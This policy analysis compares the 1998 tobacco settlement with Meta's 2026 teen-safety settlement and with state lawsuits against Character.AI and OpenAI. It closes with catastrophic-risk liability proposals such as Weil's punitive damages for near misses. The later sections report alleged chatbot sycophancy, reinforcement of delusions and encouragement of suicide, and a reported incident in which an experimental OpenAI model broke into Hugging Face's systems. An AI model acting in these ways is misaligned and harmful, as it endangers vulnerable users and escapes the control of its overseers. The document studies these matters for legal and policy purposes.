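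A committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will work with Meta to choose an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not bind the company.

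### The two settlements compared

| | Tobacco, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants that settled | Four, with about 97% of the market | One |
| Main claims | Medical costs, consumer protection, antitrust | Consumer protection, children's privacy |
| Payments | About $206 billion over 25 years, then indefinitely | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| What changes the amount | Mainly cigarette sales | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
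| Yearly cost | About 40 cents a pack | 0.6% to 0.9% of 2025 revenue |
| Conduct limits | Marketing, lobbying and joint research | How the product works for teenagers |
| How long they last | No end date | Five years for the daily limit, ten if rivals join |
| Evidence | Public archive of company documents | Confidential audit reports |
| Use of the money | Unrestricted | Suggested uses, none required |
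| Individual lawsuits | Continue | Continue |

The guaranteed payments of about $1.2 billion a year are roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The tobacco payments of 40 cents a pack were about a sixth of the retail price just after the settlement, and a larger share of what the manufacturers received.

The form of the payments matters more than their size. The tobacco payments reduced smoking mainly by raising the price of cigarettes. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that free platforms have no price to raise. Meta's guaranteed payments also stay the same however many hours teenagers spend on Instagram. The states therefore avoid the awkward financial interest in continued sales that the tobacco formula gave them, but any benefit to teenagers has to come from the conduct limits or from how the states use the money.

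Those limits restrict the product itself more than anything in the tobacco agreement did, but the public will learn less about how well they work. The tobacco companies' documents became public, whereas Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, as saying that the states must keep the Meta audits confidential. Lawrence adds that the auditor's stated task is to check whether Meta has introduced the promised features. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, thinks that when the states draw up the auditor's work plan, they could still add measures of actual harm, such as whether teenagers sleep better.

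As with the tobacco money, states can choose how to spend the Meta settlement. PPC Land reports that the settlement lists purposes such as crisis lines but requires none of them. A state can still restrict its own spending, as Minnesota's legislature did when it reserved all of the state's Juul money for fighting youth addiction to tobacco and nicotine.

The Meta case differs from the tobacco settlement in that school districts can still sue Meta, whereas the 1998 release covered cities and counties. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, contrasts tobacco with the thousands of suits that can go forward against Meta, but smokers also kept the right to sue in 1998.

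### Paying extra if rivals join

Unlike the tobacco companies, Meta settled alone, and its competitors could still let teenagers use their apps for unlimited hours. Meta therefore negotiated a second phase, which begins if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations. They can do so by settling, by coming under a state or federal law with the same requirements, or by complying voluntarily and having an outside party verify it.

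In the second phase, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would become 60 minutes on each platform. A teenager who splits the time evenly between Facebook and Instagram would still get two hours, so the change mainly affects those who use only one. Meta would also pay the states about $5 billion more. Calvert says Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok would each have to contribute about $5.3 billion. ComplexDiscovery describes a separate financial condition for rivals with annual profits above $10 billion, and that threshold is probably why Calvert leaves out Snap.

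A newcomer can undo the arrangement if it does not accept equivalent limits, because the condition of industry-wide adoption may then fail. The clause applies to an app that resembles the existing platforms, has at least 5 million teenage users, and is used by them for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. Meta also gets any easier terms that a settling state gives a competitor for comparable claims.

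Like the NPM adjustment, which cuts tobacco payments when signatories lose sales to outsiders, the Meta clause gives states a financial reason to impose a settling company's burdens on its competitors. States can lose money under the tobacco clause, but the Meta clause offers them a bonus on top of guaranteed money that they keep even if no rival joins. The tobacco escrow laws also apply from a small manufacturer's first cigarette, whereas a new social media app can grow to millions of teenage users before it counts under the Meta clause.

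That threshold partly addresses the concern of Lawrence, who called the settlement a "Trojan horse" and warned that its rules could burden startups whose business models are less addictive. But a successful app of that kind would eventually reach 5 million teenagers, and might then have to adopt limits designed for Instagram. Platformer objects that the whole arrangement is a prisoner's dilemma that Meta presents as moral leadership.

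Cooper doubted that all three rivals would agree, but suggested that a single state could release the extra money by passing a law with the same requirements. If Calvert is right about the contributions from Google and TikTok, a law on design alone would not be enough to release it.

Meta published an open letter to TikTok and YouTube on the day of the settlement and began advertising to press them to join. TikTok reportedly refused to run the advertisements. It had its own $400 million settlement with the Justice Department that week, and in late September it agreed to time limits for teenagers in Alabama, in a deal that Agence France-Presse described as modeled on Meta's. An agreement between one state and one company does not meet the condition for the second phase. In early October, Shahid (2026) wrote in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that it was still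 unclear whether Meta's rivals would follow. Minnesota and Illinois have their own suits against TikTok, and Texas was due to take the company to trial in the fall.

### Objections to the deal

Turley (2026) argues in *Monopoly Money* that Meta settled cheaply and that users will bear much of the cost, as smokers did. New Mexico's result supports the first point, since its $942 million comes to about $440 per resident, while the settling states are guaranteed about $43 per resident, or $60 if all the rivals join. Meta may also recover some of the settlement money through lower taxes, because the states must report at least half of it as restitution, which companies can usually deduct.

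But appeals courts can cut a judgment, as they did with the largest tobacco verdicts, and Turley himself doubts the legal basis of some of the claims. Claims with a weak legal basis would be worth less in a settlement. His point about users is weaker, because users pay nothing for Facebook or Instagram, and a fixed yearly sum does not raise the cost of showing one more advertisement, so Meta has little new reason to charge advertisers more.

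Shahid, a legal fellow at Tech Justice Law, objects that the settlement limits teenagers' hours but not the features that keep them scrolling. The personalized feed and automatic video playback are on by default, and most people keep default settings. Mosseri testified that Instagram had struggled to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature. Shahid would have turned off the personalized feed and automatic playback by default and banned targeted advertising to minors. Cooper agrees that the settlement's main omission is the ranking algorithm.

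First Amendment law may explain much of that gap. Choosing which posts to show is close to the editorial judgment that the amendment protects, whereas a time limit applies regardless of what the posts contain. Lawrence notes that the settlement's provisions on content mostly commit Meta to continue what it already does. Jain shares many of Shahid's complaints but believes the attorneys general obtained more than state legislatures could have, because companies so often challenge child safety laws on free speech grounds.

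EFF, by contrast, argues that the settlement restricts too much. It objects that adults must go through age checks that threaten their anonymity and get no new privacy protections in return. Teenagers who want looser limits must accept supervision that shows a parent the usernames of everyone they exchange messages with. EFF also fears that an attorney general could use the content rules to press Meta into hiding posts about abortion or sexual health. The settlement does require Meta to delete most age-check data once it has established a user's age, though only within a "reasonable" time. The content rules use Meta's existing categories.

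The speech objection has more force here than it had against the tobacco settlement. Cigarette makers gave up their own right to advertise, whereas Meta has agreed to limits on what its users can see and when they can speak, and those users were not parties to the case.

The criticisms Calvert collects include claims that some of these terms would be unconstitutional in a statute and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation." Critics of the tobacco settlement similarly said it was a tax that no legislature had passed. Lawrence worries more about who will supervise Meta. Six attorneys general's offices lack the staff of a federal agency, and he cites a 1994 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, that industry self-regulation needs an overseer with enough expertise to audit it.

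Lawrence also expects the settlement to both hurt and help Meta in later cases. The New Mexico judge had declined to order structural changes to Meta's platforms, partly out of concern for competition, and companies often tell courts that such changes are impractical. Meta will find both arguments harder to make now that it has accepted some of those changes. But it can also point to its compliance with the settlement and argue that it owed teenagers nothing more.

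## Can the tobacco approach work against AI companies?

States began suing AI chatbot companies in 2026, mostly under the kind of consumer protection law they had used against Meta. The tobacco approach suits harm to chatbot users fairly well, because there is evidence of what the companies knew and Section 230 probably does not protect them. It is weaker at showing harm across a whole population and calculating the cost, which were the tobacco states' strongest points. For a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, the main problem is that a suit for damages comes after the event.

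### The suits so far

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to warn them about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, and in December, 42 demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs," according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Such letters make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later, which matters because many of the penalties apply only to willful violations.

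Kentucky sued first, filing against Character.AI and its two founders on January 8, 2026. More than 20 million people a month use the company's app to talk to invented characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbots encouraged suicide, had sexual conversations with minors and posed as therapists. It brings two consumer protection claims, two privacy claims and one for unjust enrichment. The state wants an injunction, $2,000 for each willful violation and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct. Kentucky hired Motley Rice, a law firm whose co-founder Ron Motley had represented many states against the tobacco companies.

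Before Kentucky sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, but Kentucky says a child can get around the ban with a false birth date. In an earlier private case, the company pointed to its guardrails for children and its suicide prevention resources. Kentucky's suit was still pending in May 2026.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames ChatGPT for aiding mass shooters, encouraging suicides and making teenagers dependent on it. Four of its ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices, including the collection of data from children under 13. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the community's health or safety). Florida wants up to $10,000 for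 each willful violation, punitive damages, and orders restricting data collection and misleading safety claims. OpenAI had previously denied wrongdoing over such incidents and said it was strengthening ChatGPT's safeguards.

OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert lists the motion as under deliberation (*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026).

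On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan suicide or violence. They also allege that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent. *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that they are demanding strong safeguards.

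OpenAI responded to the eight suits, which are less than two months old, by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

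California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). At least ten states have now sued OpenAI, compared with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so California's Democratic attorney general has made the effort more bipartisan. Dozens of private suits are also pending.

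### What the companies knew

The tobacco companies publicly denied dangers they privately admitted, whereas AI companies often discuss the dangers of their products openly. Florida quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." It also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Such statements make it hard for OpenAI to deny that it knew of the risks, but they also help it argue that it did not hide them. Florida responds that OpenAI's advertisements, which reach far more people than its technical reports, did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

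Evidence about particular decisions is more damaging. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, used that model. OpenAI later admitted that an update had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous." Edelson (2026), a law firm suing over a school shooting in British Columbia, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account months beforehand.

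Florida based much of its account on news reports and some of it on testimony from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Kentucky obtained internal documents from Character.AI before it sued, but it had agreed to redact anything the company marked confidential. The states that sued the tobacco companies also got much of their best evidence only after they had sued. *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment* (Mak, 2026) compares the AI suits with the tobacco litigation, but the comparison will be much stronger if the states find similar documents.

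### Harm, cost and benefit

A chat log records what the chatbot wrote and when, so it can show more about one person's injury than any evidence a smoker could bring. The states that sued tobacco companies used decades of research comparing smokers with nonsmokers to estimate how much illness smoking caused, so they didn't need to prove individual cases.

Similar research on chatbots would have to compare rates of suicide or psychosis among users and otherwise similar nonusers. This is difficult because people in distress may seek out a chatbot. Users could then have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot had prevented some deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure shows how many vulnerable people use it, but not how it affects them.

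As in the Meta case, suing for consumer protection penalties lets the states avoid much of this problem. If a Florida court counted each of a million users as one willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. But Florida's negligence and product claims do require proof of causation. Its nuisance count comes closest to a recoupment claim. In it, Florida says ChatGPT has imposed "severe economic costs" on the state but gives no figure.

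The benefits of AI complicate the case further. Under Florida law, a practice is unfair only if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury it causes, and Florida's design defect claim involves a similar comparison. Cigarette makers could show few benefits, but OpenAI can point to students, programmers and small businesses that find its products useful. Florida will therefore have difficulty proving its assertion that the dangers "outweigh any benefits of having an available AI chatbot."

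Plaintiffs have a better chance with the narrower claim that a particular feature adds risk and little value. For example, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025. ChatGPT remained useful without the update, so a safer design was feasible.

### Rivals and changing products

The 1998 settlement covered nearly the whole cigarette market. According to the October suits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. The attorneys general sent their August 2025 letter to a dozen companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic. A settlement with a few of these companies might cover most users.

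AI developers outside a settlement would be harder to control than small cigarette makers. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. States could block noncompliant cigarette brands by refusing them tax stamps, but downloading a model requires no stamp, and a foreign developer without American assets has little to fear from a state court. This gap matters less for protecting teenagers, who mostly use apps whose operators a state can sue, than for stopping skilled hackers who want a model without restrictions.

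AI products also change much faster than cigarettes. All the allegations in the October suits may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. OpenAI could still owe penalties for past conduct. But a court deciding what OpenAI must change would need evidence about the current product, and a list of banned features could soon be out of date.

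### The companies' legal defenses

Section 230 does not protect a company that helps create the content at issue, even in part. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to immunity than Meta, and even Meta failed to stop many of the states' claims from going to trial. The law professor Jane Bambauer told Mak that the statute assumes an injured person can sue whoever posted the harmful content, but with a chatbot "there's just no other party to sue." Section 230 may still offer some protection when a chatbot quotes a web page, or on Character.AI, where users write some of the characters.

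Free speech is the more serious defense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked with a chatbot for months. The company argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage (WUFT, 2025), but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her decision.

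AI companies can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Training a chatbot to prefer some answers over others is arguably similar. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects the law to stay unsettled until appeals courts rule (*What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*). But the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the states could still sue OpenAI over its own safety claims. An order restricting ChatGPT's answers to users would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

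The companies also argue that a chatbot is not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability law to a mushroom guide that had led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because the fault lay in the book's ideas. Bad advice from a chatbot seems similar. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claim concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas the app expressed. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont have introduced bills based on a model law that would classify chatbots as products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The states' consumer protection claims do not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, since Florida's statute, for example, covers services as well as goods.

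Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could end far more of these claims. The judge who returned Florida's case to state court rejected "complete preemption," the theory that federal law controls a subject so fully that a state claim about it is really a federal one. Her ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal children's privacy law overrides the data claim.

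Congress could do more to limit state suits by passing a new statute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt that November. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 Mak described Congress as still lagging on AI safety legislation, and states were filing new suits as late as November. A federal law that displaced only state rules written specifically for AI would leave the older consumer protection statutes in force.

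### Why damages come too late for a catastrophe

Some of the states' claims already go beyond chatbot conversations. Florida lists human extinction among the dangers that make ChatGPT defective, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." The October suits also cite an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states demanded an explanation in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's suit has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has since found nothing comparable to the July incident.

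In some ways the tobacco model fits such harms better than it fits chatbot conversations. Few companies can train the most advanced systems. Breaking into a network is conduct rather than speech, so Section 230 and the First Amendment offer little protection. There is also some evidence of what the companies knew. Florida alleges that OpenAI said advanced AI could lead to human extinction and promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling it, but delivered 1% to 2%.

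The tobacco approach is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe. Smoking killed people steadily over decades, so the states could count the victims and sue while the industry was still able to pay. Before an AI catastrophe there are no victims to count, and afterward the company may not have enough money to pay for the harm. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about 12 times the $850 billion valuation that Florida gives for OpenAI. The company's owners can lose only what the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the case.

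Florida's September motion is unusual because it seeks an injunction, which a court can grant before the injury occurs. But courts generally want proof that harm is likely, and the judge would have to assess models that OpenAI has not yet built. The order would also leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make companies pay earlier in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a limited injury that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the company took. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

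If a type of system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $1 billion. If such systems are also likely to cause ten smaller accidents that end in successful lawsuits, each verdict should include about $100 million in punitive damages. The company then pays for the whole risk in amounts it can afford, and has a reason to reduce it. Weil would impose larger punitive damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. He would also make developers of dangerous systems liable without proof of negligence, and require them to carry insurance.

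The Hugging Face incident is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind, with an identifiable victim, a limited loss and a failure of control that might have done much more harm elsewhere. It also shows the constitutional problem with large punitive awards. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, a $100 million punitive award would be 20 times its loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be valid. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*, a 2007 case brought by a smoker's widow, the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

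A state legislature might avoid that rule by creating a civil penalty for near misses, which an attorney general would collect on behalf of the public. The penalty would still depend on an estimate of the risk. Experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and an estimate ten times higher would make the penalty ten times larger. Large penalties would also give companies a reason to hide their accidents, and the states' account of the Hugging Face incident relies on OpenAI's own admissions. The proposal also wouldn't help against a system that caused no smaller accidents before the catastrophe.
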